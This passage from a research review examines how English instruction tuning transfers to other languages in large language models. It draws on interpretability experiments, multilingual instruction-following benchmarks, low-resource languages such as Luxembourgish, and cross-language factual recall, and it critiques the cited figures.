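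This weakens the claim that models work in English internally much more than the claim that languages share a middle stage. Suppose a state is the sum of two parts, h = m + l, where m represents the meaning and l the language. The geometric probe responds strongly to l, and the logit lens responds to whichever words lie near the sum. Either could strongly indicate a particular language even if m were identical in English and Portuguese. This may be why the geometric probe could tell languages apart in nearly every layer of the mostly English OLMo 2. That finding rules out states that are identical across languages, but not a shared component within them.

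Other work suggests that the shared stage doesn't depend on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models trained on text that was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English. The researchers broke the models' processing into smaller components and found that those in the early and late layers mostly responded to a single language, while those in the middle responded to several. Components for articles and prepositions, however, stayed language-specific throughout. According to the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have found the same structure in models trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English.

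### Changing the meaning and the language separately

Stronger evidence for sharing comes from experiments that alter a model's states. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. Llama 2 7B was translating the German word for "book" into Italian in the first run and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the second. They copied the state of the prompt's last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

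When the researchers copied the state from one of the first 12 layers, the model still wrote the Chinese word for "lemon". When they copied it from about layers 12 to 16, the model wrote "limone", Italian for "lemon". When they copied it from later layers, the model wrote "libro", Italian for "book". The state from layers 12 to 16 changed the language without changing the concept, so the model must represent the two at least partly separately.

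The state contained the output language before it contained the concept, even though words in that language appear only in the last layers. So the output language is probably set earlier, and the late layers then produce the words in it. Dumas and colleagues note that other researchers found the opposite order when models recalled facts, so the order may depend on the task.

A second experiment tested whether languages share one representation of "book" or have separate ones, such as German-book and Russian-book, with a different translation route for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same concept from five prompts with different input and output languages, then inserted the average in place of the state for "lemon". Averaging should preserve a shared meaning and blend only the language parts, so the model could still translate the concept, but it should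 garble separate representations. The model translated the averaged concept into Chinese more reliably than a concept taken from a single prompt. The result held for five other models, including a larger Llama 2 and the multilingual Aya 23.

This is good evidence for shared representations of simple words such as "book", but it doesn't show that representations are also shared for long instructions or for ideas that only one language has a word for. Dumas and colleagues suggest that shared representations would explain why English-only tuning generalizes, but their experiments involved no tuning.

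*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) examines a more abstract property, whether the model knows the answer to a question. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect this from Qwen2.5-7B's internal states in one language, then tested them in others. The classifiers transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19, as the three-stage account predicts. Even at layer 19, sharing across languages was incomplete, since an English-trained classifier's accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer.

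*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), an older study, connects sharing to transfer more directly. It pretrained small models in which two languages had some layers of their own and shared the rest, then tuned only the shared layers on English examples. When the three lowest layers were separate, the other language still benefited reasonably well. When the six lowest layers and the token representations were separate, its accuracy fell to chance, even though it still used the upper layers tuned on English. The separate lower layers presumably produced states that the upper layers couldn't use. These models classified text rather than writing it, but the result is what the argument about E and M predicts.

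In today's models, the evidence for this link is mostly correlational. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that transfer between two languages depended much more on how closely the model aligned them internally than on how similar the languages are. That would help explain why linguistic similarity predicted so little in Shaham and colleagues' study, although the 2026 study gave models examples in the prompt instead of tuning them.

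### Correcting the reply language in the last layers

If the late layers mainly put a finished answer into words, a model could solve a problem correctly and still reply in the wrong language. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) induced this failure in Qwen-3-32B using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. When the whole prompt was in one language, 45% of replies were in that language and 52% of answers were correct. When English instructions surrounded the foreign-language question, only 8% of replies were in the question's language, but accuracy rose to 61%.

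The ability to solve the problem and the choice of reply language can therefore change in opposite directions. How far language consistency falls is less certain. The researchers describe these figures as averages over six languages, including English, but English replies to English questions would alone contribute almost 17 points, so the 8% probably covers only the other five languages. An English reply to English instructions also isn't clearly a mistake.

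Tamo and colleagues then tuned only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B, which contain just under 5% of its weights. They used about 2,000 business questions with worked answers in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The table compares the results, in percent, with those from tuning the whole model.

| Test | Right language: before | Last two layers | All layers | Correct: before | Last two layers | All layers |
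|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English instructions | 8.4 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| Math, English instructions | 6.8 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 57.0 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| Math, one language throughout | 65.6 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 66.6 | 86.8 | 90.5 |

Tuning the last two layers was enough to correct the reply language, and the correction carried over from business questions to math and other subjects. Language consistency was above 98% on these subjects and on two of three reading tests, and 97.6% on the third, which included misleading English answers.

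The results fit the three-stage account less well than Tamo and colleagues suggest. If the last layers only determined the wording, tuning them shouldn't have raised math accuracy by 20 points or more. The training answers included step-by-step reasoning, so the model may also have learned to write out its work or to present answers in a form the test accepted.

Two of their checks are also weak. Tuning a random selection of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero, which they take as evidence that the last layers are special. But that training may have broken the model, and on MMLU with English instructions 98.3% of its replies were still in the right language. They also report that the middle layers' states were as similar across languages after tuning as before. This had to be true because the middle layers were frozen and come before the tuned layers, so the same prompt produces the same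 middle states before and after tuning.

### Comparing models before and after tuning

Most of these studies examine only finished models, so they can show that languages share a middle stage but not that English tuning improved it. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, where they compared the weights of Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning it on English math problems. The first 16 of its 32 layers hardly changed, and most of the change was in the second half.

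They then restored the first five and last two layers to their original weights. The model kept its improvement in math, so it didn't need the changes in those layers. Models tuned on general, non-math instructions in Japanese, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu instead changed most in the first few and last few layers.

The researchers therefore combined the two kinds of model, taking the middle layers from the math model and the outer layers from the language model. The table shows the average percentage of grade-school math problems solved.

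| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 56.0 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 12.0 |
| Tuned on English math | 66.2 | 42.7 | 38.3 | 29.5 | 20.1 |
| Tuned on the test language, no math | – | 35.9 | 33.5 | 24.7 | 20.0 |
| Combined | – | 38.5 | 37.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 |

English math tuning raised accuracy by 10 points in English and by about 9 in Japanese and Bengali, so most of the benefit transferred. The combined model did better than either of the two models it was built from in Swahili and Telugu, which suggests the two kinds of tuning improved partly separate abilities. It did worse on average than the math model in Japanese and Bengali. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected the math models partly by their scores on this test.

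Bandarkar and colleagues attribute the method's success to models doing most of their processing in English, but the method would work just as well if the middle layers were language-neutral. Their results also show only roughly where the math improvement is, because 25 layers kept their changes and some of those may be language-specific. A stricter test would restore the middle layers and keep only the outer changes, which should remove the gain in every language.

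Two other studies changed the middle layers by tuning, though not on English alone. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) tuned one third of Gemma-7B at a time to reduce false statements in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Tuning the middle third worked best, better than tuning the whole model, while tuning the lowest third made performance worse. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that tuning on translation changed the middle layers' states most, and changed them more when the data covered more languages. The change was modest, with an average similarity to the original states of 0.91 in the most affected layer.

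Several comparisons suggest that tuning preserves sharing that pretraining had already produced:

- In *First Align, then Predict* (2021), the similarity between English and Russian states in multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model, rose and fell across the layers in the same way before and after task tuning.
- *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the geometric relations between languages in Qwen2.5 survived instruction tuning and preference training.
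- For *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), researchers compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no consistent change in how much languages shared the components that make verbs agree with their subjects.
- Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to move the middle layers toward English, because tuning data are often less multilingual than pretraining data, but found little systematic shift.

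These findings fit the idea that English tuning works through a shared stage that the base model already has, but they don't show how. The tuning data for some of the models, such as BLOOMZ in the grammar study, also included more than English. The fact that the sharing stayed the same doesn't show where the model learned to answer requests.

The link between the shared stage and instruction following is therefore still only a plausible inference. The English-only evidence comes from math in one recent model and from much older classifiers. None of these studies tuned a modern base model on varied English requests and then tested whether restoring its middle layers removed the improvement in Portuguese or Hindi. Math may also be a favorable case, because the steps of a calculation are the same in any language, while a good email to a neighbor depends much more on how speakers of that language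 phrase things.

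## Which languages gain least, and why?

The languages that gain least are usually those with very little text in the pretraining data. Kew and colleagues saw this with Llama 2 in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, none of which appears in its developers' breakdown of that data. A language identifier classed the tuned model's replies as being in the right language, but they were mostly nonsense, and the model's scores stayed low however many tuning languages were added.

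The problem extended beyond open-ended writing to a reading test, where the model only had to repeat the right words from a passage. Its accuracy in Greek and Hindi stayed low with every tuning mixture.

### Why the limit seems to lie in pretraining

Kew and colleagues tested all the languages on the same tuned models, so differences in tuning can't explain why only some improved. The amount of pretraining text can explain the difference. Helpfulness rose in both the high-resource group and the medium-resource group, which starts at about 0.2 billion tokens. A language missing from the breakdown of pretraining data probably has less than 0.1 billion. Distance from English explains the results less well. Icelandic didn't improve, although it is a Germanic language that uses the Latin alphabet, while the two groups that improved included Chinese and Korean.

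Tuning sets are also too small to teach a language. Each mixture has 3,200 conversations, each truncated to 1,024 tokens, for a total of at most 3.3 million tokens, about a thousandth of the German text in Llama 2's pretraining data. The mixtures also contained no Greek, Hindi or Icelandic.

This explanation is still an inference, because Kew and colleagues don't know how much text Llama 2 saw in the three languages. A direct test would be to train the same base model on more Icelandic text, repeat the tuning and check whether the replies start to make sense.

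### How large are the gaps in newer models?

Newer models do far better in Hindi than Llama 2 did, but less widely used languages still lag. In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested models in 14 South Asian languages. They translated the prompts in IFEval, an English set with automatically checkable conditions. They also replaced references such as "President of USA" with local ones and had native speakers reject bad prompts. A second set uses topics from texts in each language, bringing the total to about 800 prompts per language.

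The table shows the percentage of prompts for which models met every condition. It covers the 321 translated prompts that passed the check in all the languages.

| Model | English | Average of 14 languages | Hindi | Odia | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
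| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5 | 60.6 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.3 | 38.8 | 70.4 | 35.5 | 29.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1 | 26.1 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 22.1 |

The gap between English and the 14-language average is 5 to 6 points for the two strongest models here and 39 for the smallest. Even Aya Expanse, which is labeled multilingual, scores less than half as high in Odia as in English, though its Hindi score is within 7 points of its English score.

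These checks can overrate weak models. Models were good at avoiding a forbidden word but bad at including a required one. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the models understand the words but can't produce the exact forms. But any reply that never mentions the forbidden word passes, even if it is nonsense, so success on these prompts is weak evidence of understanding.

Models also had trouble when instructed in another language to reply in English. On these requests, they scored an average of 28 points lower with Hindi prompts than with English ones, compared with 11 to 16 points lower on other kinds of requests. The models must have misinterpreted the request or failed to act on it, since poor Hindi writing can't be the cause when the reply should be in English.

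Some of the measured gap may come from translation. Jayakumar and colleagues cite a 30-language benchmark on which machine-translated prompts lowered measured accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with localized ones. They localized their own prompts, but some conditions on the reply remain awkward. For example, starting with a given word can be nearly impossible in a language with a different word order.

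In *XIFBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested conditions that a program can't check, such as a particular tone or an assumed role. They broke each of 558 instructions into separate requirements and asked GPT-4o whether a reply met each one. The table shows the percentage of instructions for which a model met every requirement.

| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
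|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 73.8 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.9 | 48.9 | 58.2 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.7 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 57.2 | 51.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 41.0 | 21.1 | 1.1 |

Qwen 2.5 72B did much better than Llama 3.1 70B in Chinese but much worse in Swahili. Differences in how each model's training data covered the languages would explain this better than Swahili being a harder language, which should have lowered both models' scores by similar amounts.

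The all-or-nothing score exaggerates the drops. Llama 3.1 70B met 80.9% of the individual requirements in Hindi but completed only 42.7% of the instructions. An average instruction has 4.66 requirements, so a model that met each one independently 80.9% of the time would complete about 0.809^4.66, or 37%, of the instructions. Llama did slightly better than that, so combining requirements doesn't seem to have caused any extra difficulty, although Li and colleagues take such differences as a sign that models can follow single requirements but struggle with whole instructions.

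GPT-4o's own scores are less trustworthy, because it wrote the added conditions and judged every reply, including its own.

Models can have problems even in well-resourced languages that translated tests miss. For *M-IFEval*, Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) wrote new prompts in French, Spanish and Japanese, including conditions specific to each language. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.7% in Spanish, 91.3% in French and 75.7% in Japanese. Its Japanese score rose to 84.8% on the kinds of condition that also exist in the English test, which means that the Japanese-specific conditions caused much of the shortfall. When asked to avoid katakana, a Japanese script, eight models did so only 14.3% of the time overall. No model used the letter "ñ" the requested number of times.

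Dussolle and colleagues contrast this with good results on similar English requests, such as using the letter "c" at least 60 times. That comparison is unfair because a minimum is much easier to meet than an exact count.

Developers rarely publish figures of this kind by language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* covers four 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but it uses Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU knowledge test in 42 languages. It gives each result as a percentage of the same model's English score. In an older edition of the table, from the time of Claude Opus 4.1, the first model listed reached 96.8% in Hindi, 89.8% in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba. The weakest model reached 52.7% in Yoruba.

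Lucky guesses inflate these percentages, as they did in the classifier study above. A knowledge test also doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions.

None of these results measures transfer from English tuning. Most developers don't disclose their tuning data, and a released model may have seen many instructions in Hindi and almost none in Odia. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, but its 14-language average is 11 points higher and its English score only 3 points higher. Something in its training narrowed the gap, but we can't tell from the scores whether it was pretraining, tuning or both.

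### Do relatedness, script and tokenization predict transfer?

Controlled experiments are better evidence of what predicts transfer, but their results appear to conflict. Shaham and colleagues found no strong effect of script or similarity among seven Slavic languages. They also found only a weak correlation (0.22) between a language's share of PaLM 2's pretraining data and how much tuning on it helped other languages.

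That correlation doesn't contradict the Llama 2 results, because it concerns the language of the tuning data rather than the language of the test. Hindi may be a poor language to tune on for reasons unrelated to how well a model can learn to answer in Hindi. The correlation is also very imprecise, since with 11 languages a measured value of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

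Their scoring would also hide much of the effect of pretraining on the test language, because the comparison model starts from the same base model. If PaLM 2 had seen almost no Estonian, both models would write bad Estonian and might well tie. They also chose their main test languages from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data, which left out the languages where a lack of pretraining text is most likely to matter.

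Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found that script and family do matter in pretraining. They compared models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. Each single-language model trained on 42 billion tokens, and the researchers recorded how well it predicted new text. They then asked how many tokens in total, T billion, the two-language model needed to do equally well in the same language. The transfer score is:

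(2 × 42 − T) / 42

If T is 84, the two-language model has trained on 42 billion tokens of the language in question, so the other half of its data neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion tokens in total, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, meaning the other language hurt.

Pairs of languages that share a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. Sharing a language family also helped. Both averages are negative, which suggests that a shared script usually reduced interference without producing a net benefit. Some languages did help one another, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison.

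How much one language helped another didn't predict how much the second helped the first. The correlation across all pairs was −0.11, although pairs that share both family and script were more symmetrical. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison.

The full grid has 1,444 language pairs (38 × 38), but Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 directly and estimated the rest from other training results. The estimates matched the measurements well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), but they are less certain for individual pairs than the size of the grid suggests.

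The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Longpre and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns to predict text in a language, which related words and shared spelling should speed up. Shaham and colleagues started with a model already pretrained on the languages and measured how well a way of responding carried over from one language to another. Spanish text might therefore help a model learn Catalan during pretraining, after which English tuning works about as well for Catalan as for Spanish. Shaham's Slavic experiment also covered only one language family and two scripts, while Longpre's grid covers many families and scripts.

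Ji and Chen's results don't fit such a neat division, because family similarity often predicted accuracy after tuning. However, their similarity measure partly counted the test language itself.

Tokenization is one possible explanation for the effect of script. A tokenizer built mostly from English text will usually keep "water" as a single token but may split the Greek or Hindi word into letters or even smaller pieces. The model then has to build the meaning from fragments that were rare in its training data, and it can't reuse tokens from languages it handles well. Longpre and colleagues suspect that shared tokens are a main cause of the benefit from a shared script, but they didn't isolate the effect of those tokens.

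Other evidence suggests shared tokens aren't essential. Shaham and colleagues cite the 2019 study of models with separate lower layers as showing that shared weights matter more than a shared vocabulary. Icelandic also shows that a familiar alphabet isn't enough.

### Luxembourgish, a language that should be easy

Luxembourgish has nearly every advantage a low-resource language could have. It is closely related to German, borrows heavily from French and uses the Latin alphabet. It has about 400,000 speakers, but more Wikipedia articles than Igbo or Yoruba, which each have at least 50 times as many speakers. Even so, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, report that large commercial models are noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in neighboring languages and often confuse it with German. They treat Luxembourgish as a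 rough upper limit on what transfer can do for low-resource languages, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption.

Transfer seems to help models understand a language more than write it fluently. When Philippy's team tried GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, it could pick out useful passages in Luxembourgish articles but couldn't reliably write the language. Luxembourgish's resemblance to German may help a model read it but also make the model more likely to write German instead. Transfer from other languages can't provide facts that appear mainly in Luxembourgish sources, such as details of local history.

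Some skills transfer badly even with examples in the target language. A common way to teach a model to sort texts by topic is to tune it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then ask it whether a text implies "This text is about politics." This worked poorly in Luxembourgish whether the tuning examples were in English, French, German or Luxembourgish. Training the model to recognize synonyms and translations from a dictionary worked better. Philippy and colleagues suggest that judging whether one sentence follows from another is harder and required more understanding of Luxembourgish than the model had.

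*LUXINSTRUCT*, a data set by Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), is designed to use what models already do well. Most of its instructions are in English, French or German, but all its answers are in Luxembourgish and come from Wikipedia, news articles or a dictionary. For the Wikipedia part, GPT-4.1-mini selected a passage and wrote an English question that the passage answers. In one example, the question is when Murcia became an autonomous community, and the answer is a sentence copied from the Luxembourgish article. The model never had to write Luxembourgish, so its mistakes in the language couldn't end up in the answers.

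The set contains 391,551 of these mixed-language pairs and another 145,793 entirely in Luxembourgish. But it covers only seven kinds of task, and in many pairs the answer is a translated word, an example sentence or a headline. Only about a quarter of the mixed-language pairs contain open-ended questions.

To test the approach, the researchers gave Gemma 3 sample pairs in the prompt and had three judge models rate its replies to 50 new Luxembourgish instructions. The table shows average ratings out of 100.

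| Sample pairs in the prompt | Fluency, 12B | Relevance, 12B | Fluency, 27B | Relevance, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 69.2 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Eight, instructions in Luxembourgish | 60.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 87.1 |
| Eight, instructions in English | 63.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 89.3 |

For the 27B model, samples with Luxembourgish instructions gave most of the improvement, and switching the instructions to English added only 2 to 4 points. Every sample had a Luxembourgish answer, which may have mattered more than the language of the instructions. The comparison also favors English, because GPT-4.5 translated the instructions into Luxembourgish. Luxembourgish instructions written by a native speaker might have worked as well as the English ones, or better.

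Two people agreed closely with the judge models, but they saw only pairs of replies on which all three models had already agreed, and the calculation excluded ties. Agreement is probably lower on less obvious cases.

The researchers also tuned six small models on part of the data, but measured only how similar their internal states became across languages. English and French instructions brought Luxembourgish closer to the other languages than Luxembourgish instructions did. German instructions often did worse, even though German is similar to Luxembourgish. Greater similarity between internal states may help transfer, but it doesn't show that the tuned models wrote better Luxembourgish. The evidence for better writing comes entirely from tests that put examples in the prompt.

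### Translated data, native data or more pretraining?

Translating English tuning pairs is the cheapest remedy, but it works worst where developers need it most. A machine translator also learns from existing text, so its Luxembourgish is likely to contain mistakes that the tuned model will copy. Collections of translated sentences can be much worse than their labels suggest. Philippy and colleagues ran a language identifier over four English–Luxembourgish collections and found that the supposed Luxembourgish was often in another language:

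| Collection | "Luxembourgish" text in another language |
|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 0.8% |
| NLLB | 21.4% |
| KDE4 | 70.1% |
| CCMatrix | 99.4% |

The language identifier may have misclassified some Luxembourgish as German, but that could hardly explain the figure for CCMatrix. A developer who chose a collection only for its size could end up training on almost no Luxembourgish.

Native data avoids translation errors and can include local subjects, but few low-resource languages have enough of it. Pairing existing native text with instructions in a well-resourced language creates more tuning data without anyone having to write the answers. This still takes knowledge of the language. To match Luxembourgish news articles with English and French ones, for example, Philippy's team had to deal with separate websites and with articles that covered the same event differently for different readers.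 They compared sentences only in articles published within three days of each other.

A small native set is also valuable for testing. Without one, a developer may not notice that a model's fluent-looking replies are nonsense, as Llama 2's were in Icelandic.

If a model can barely write a language, more pretraining seems the most direct remedy, though it needs the most text. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model on one language from scratch with continuing to train a multilingual model on it. Continuing was better until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Developers with only 300 million tokens of text in a language would have to repeat all of it about 480 times to reach even the lower figure, so they should almost certainly start from an existing multilingual model. But repetition has diminishing returns, which the researchers already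 saw in Hindi and Swahili.

Adding many languages at once also uses up a model's capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, because training on one language also improves the model in others. The estimate assumes equal amounts of text in every language, which is rarely possible when the set includes languages with little available text, such as Luxembourgish.

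The best way to improve a weak language depends on what the model can already do in it. If the model writes Hindi well but ignores some instructions, a modest number of good Hindi examples may be enough. If it can't write coherent Icelandic, the developer probably needs more Icelandic text first, and translated instructions are unlikely to make up for the lack of it. For a language like Luxembourgish, which models read better than they write, native answers paired with English instructions are a promising option, though tuning on them hasn't yet been shown to produce better replies.

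## Are answers as factually accurate in other languages as in English?

Models usually make more factual errors in other languages than in English, but on local subjects they often do better in the local language. Chirkova and Nikoulina tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on English alone and had human readers score its replies 2 for no factual errors, 1 for some and 0 for many. The average score was 1.80 in English and 1.46 across French, Portuguese and Russian. These averages exclude replies in the wrong language.

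In the clearest example, the model explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often invented them in the other languages. The model was least fluent in Russian, yet its factual accuracy score was higher there (1.63) than in Portuguese (1.43) or French (1.33). Different readers graded each language, though, and some may have been stricter than others.

Neither translated tuning data nor a multilingual base model made answers in other languages as accurate as those in English. Adding translations into the three languages lowered the average rating outside English from 1.46 to 1.24. After English tuning, TowerBase, a Llama 2 model with extra multilingual pretraining, got 1.31, compared with 1.42 for the original Llama 2 of the same size. GPT-3.5's ratings, which covered more prompts, also fell when translations were added, but they were higher for TowerBase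 than for the original (1.59 compared with 1.45), so the result for the multilingual base model is less certain.

The human ratings come from only 30 prompts per language. In English, the 7B model scored 1.90 and the 13B model 1.80, which suggests that differences of 0.1 are mostly noise. The gap between 1.80 and 1.46 is much larger, but it covers three high-resource languages and a model from 2023. The readers graded only tuned models, so we can't tell from their ratings whether English tuning made the French answers less accurate or whether Llama 2 was already worse at recalling facts in French.

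### Missing facts and facts the model can state in only one language

Asking a model the same question in several languages helps distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge it can't use in a particular language. If a model gets the rules of baseball wrong in both French and English, it probably never learned them, but if it gets them wrong only in French, it has the knowledge and can't use it in French. Correct answers in every language don't prove that knowledge carries over, since a model that can name the capital of France in ten languages may have read it separately in each.

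In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that appear mostly in one language. They picked Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. The languages were English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Portuguese and Spanish. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators removed general-knowledge questions and added missing context, such as specifying the Israeli version of the TV show "Survivor". One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia.

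The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. The transfer score is the share of the questions a model answers correctly in the original language that it also answers correctly in another language. The overall score is the share of all questions that it answers correctly in both languages. The first column of the table shows the share it answers correctly in the original language, which is the overall score divided by the transfer score. All figures are percentages.

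| Model | Right in the original language | Of those, right in the other language (transfer) | Right in both (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 67.0 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 60.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 40.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 23.5 | 2.8 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro couldn't answer about a third of the questions even in the original language, and it failed to carry about a third of its correct answers over to other languages. The small models mostly lacked the facts. The transfer score seems to count the original-language version of each question as a success. Without those versions, Gemini's score would be about 62%.

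Increasing model size improved knowledge of facts more than the ability to transfer them between languages. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, and the overall score kept rising almost up to the largest model. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a model five times that size scored only about 7 points higher.

Transfer was much better between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 23.5% of its correct answers from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, although the set has only 16 German questions. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet. Names may be part of the reason, because a model can copy "Tobias Meister" unchanged into Indonesian but has to respell it in Japanese. It also has to recognize respelled names in questions, which can fail. In *Language Models' Factuality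 Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi it misread the name as part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

To see what was stopping the models, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Help in the prompt | Transfer (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
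| None | 62.3 | 34.5 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4 | 35.3 |
| Name of the original language | 70.0 | 41.4 |
| Name of the language and title of the article | 75.8 | 47.4 |
| Text of the article in the original language | 96.0 | 94.3 |

When given the article, the model could almost always read the German and answer in Japanese, so its main difficulty was recalling the fact. The gain from naming the language suggests that the model had learned some facts it didn't recall from the question alone. The gain from providing the title is harder to interpret because the title is sometimes the answer, as it is for Tobias Meister.

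### Asking about local facts in the local language

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) cover more languages (31) and more popular subjects in *MultiLoKo*. They started from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, and annotators rejected topics that are well known worldwide. Native speakers then wrote 500 difficult questions per language, and translators put the non-English ones into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average of the 11 models tested, at 34.4% correct, but its best and worst languages were almost 35 points apart.

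These scores probably understate the models' factual accuracy, because an answer counts only if it matches a listed answer word for word, and chat models often add other words. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 72B scored 2.5%, while the base version scored 19.7%.

Hupkes and Bogoychev also took the questions that a model answered correctly in the local language or in English, and checked how many it answered correctly in both. Even for the best models, the figure was only 46%. This isn't directly comparable to the 65% on ECLEKTIC, because the two percentages measure different things. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly in Korean, 30 in English and 19 in both. It has answered 41 correctly in at least one language, so its score is 19 out of 41, or 46%. But 19 of the 30 questions it answered correctly in Korean, or 63%, carried over to English. The two benchmarks therefore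 give roughly similar estimates of how much knowledge carries over. Strict matching may also lower the 46%, since a correct name with an unexpected spelling can be marked wrong in one language but not the other.

The three best models scored 3 to 6 points higher when the question was in the local language than when it was in English, even though models are generally stronger in English. Hindi was an exception, as models answered the Hindi questions better in English translation. Hupkes and Bogoychev suggest that for Hindi, Urdu and Bengali, the models' weak command of the language may be a bigger problem than the difficulty of the questions.

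*LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests. The table shows percent accuracy on the original questions and on their English translations.

| Model | Chinese test: original | In English | Korean test: original | In English | Arabic test: original | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
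| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7 | 61.2 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7 | 52.8 | 69.6 | 62.1 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 66.5 |

Accuracy was higher in the original language in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Arabic. Kang and Kim used Google Translate, so bad translations may explain some of the advantage. In Hupkes and Bogoychev's tests, the three best models scored 4 to 6 points lower on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. An effect of that size could explain several of the smaller gaps, but probably not Gemini's 10-point drops in Chinese and Korean.

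Aggarwal and colleagues asked simpler questions, such as which country a city or an artist is from, in 13 languages. Llama 3 70B answered 2.4% of the questions incorrectly when they were in the language of the country concerned and 9.9% when they were in other languages. All 14 models they tested made more errors in the other languages, and some of the gaps were much larger. Gemma 2 2B's error rates were 10% and 46%.

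In this test, however, the language of the question hints at the answer. A model with no knowledge of cities that answered "Thailand" to every question in Thai would be right about every Thai city and wrong about all the others. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that models rely on such cues. When a prompt stated that Li Wei lives in Russia, Mistral 7B contradicted it because the name is Chinese. Some of the measured advantage therefore probably comes from guessing rather than better recall.

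The models in these tests all date from early 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better. Anthropic's results by language for its 2026 models don't show whether they do, because that test mostly covers subjects that a model can learn about in many languages.

### Where the right answer gets lost

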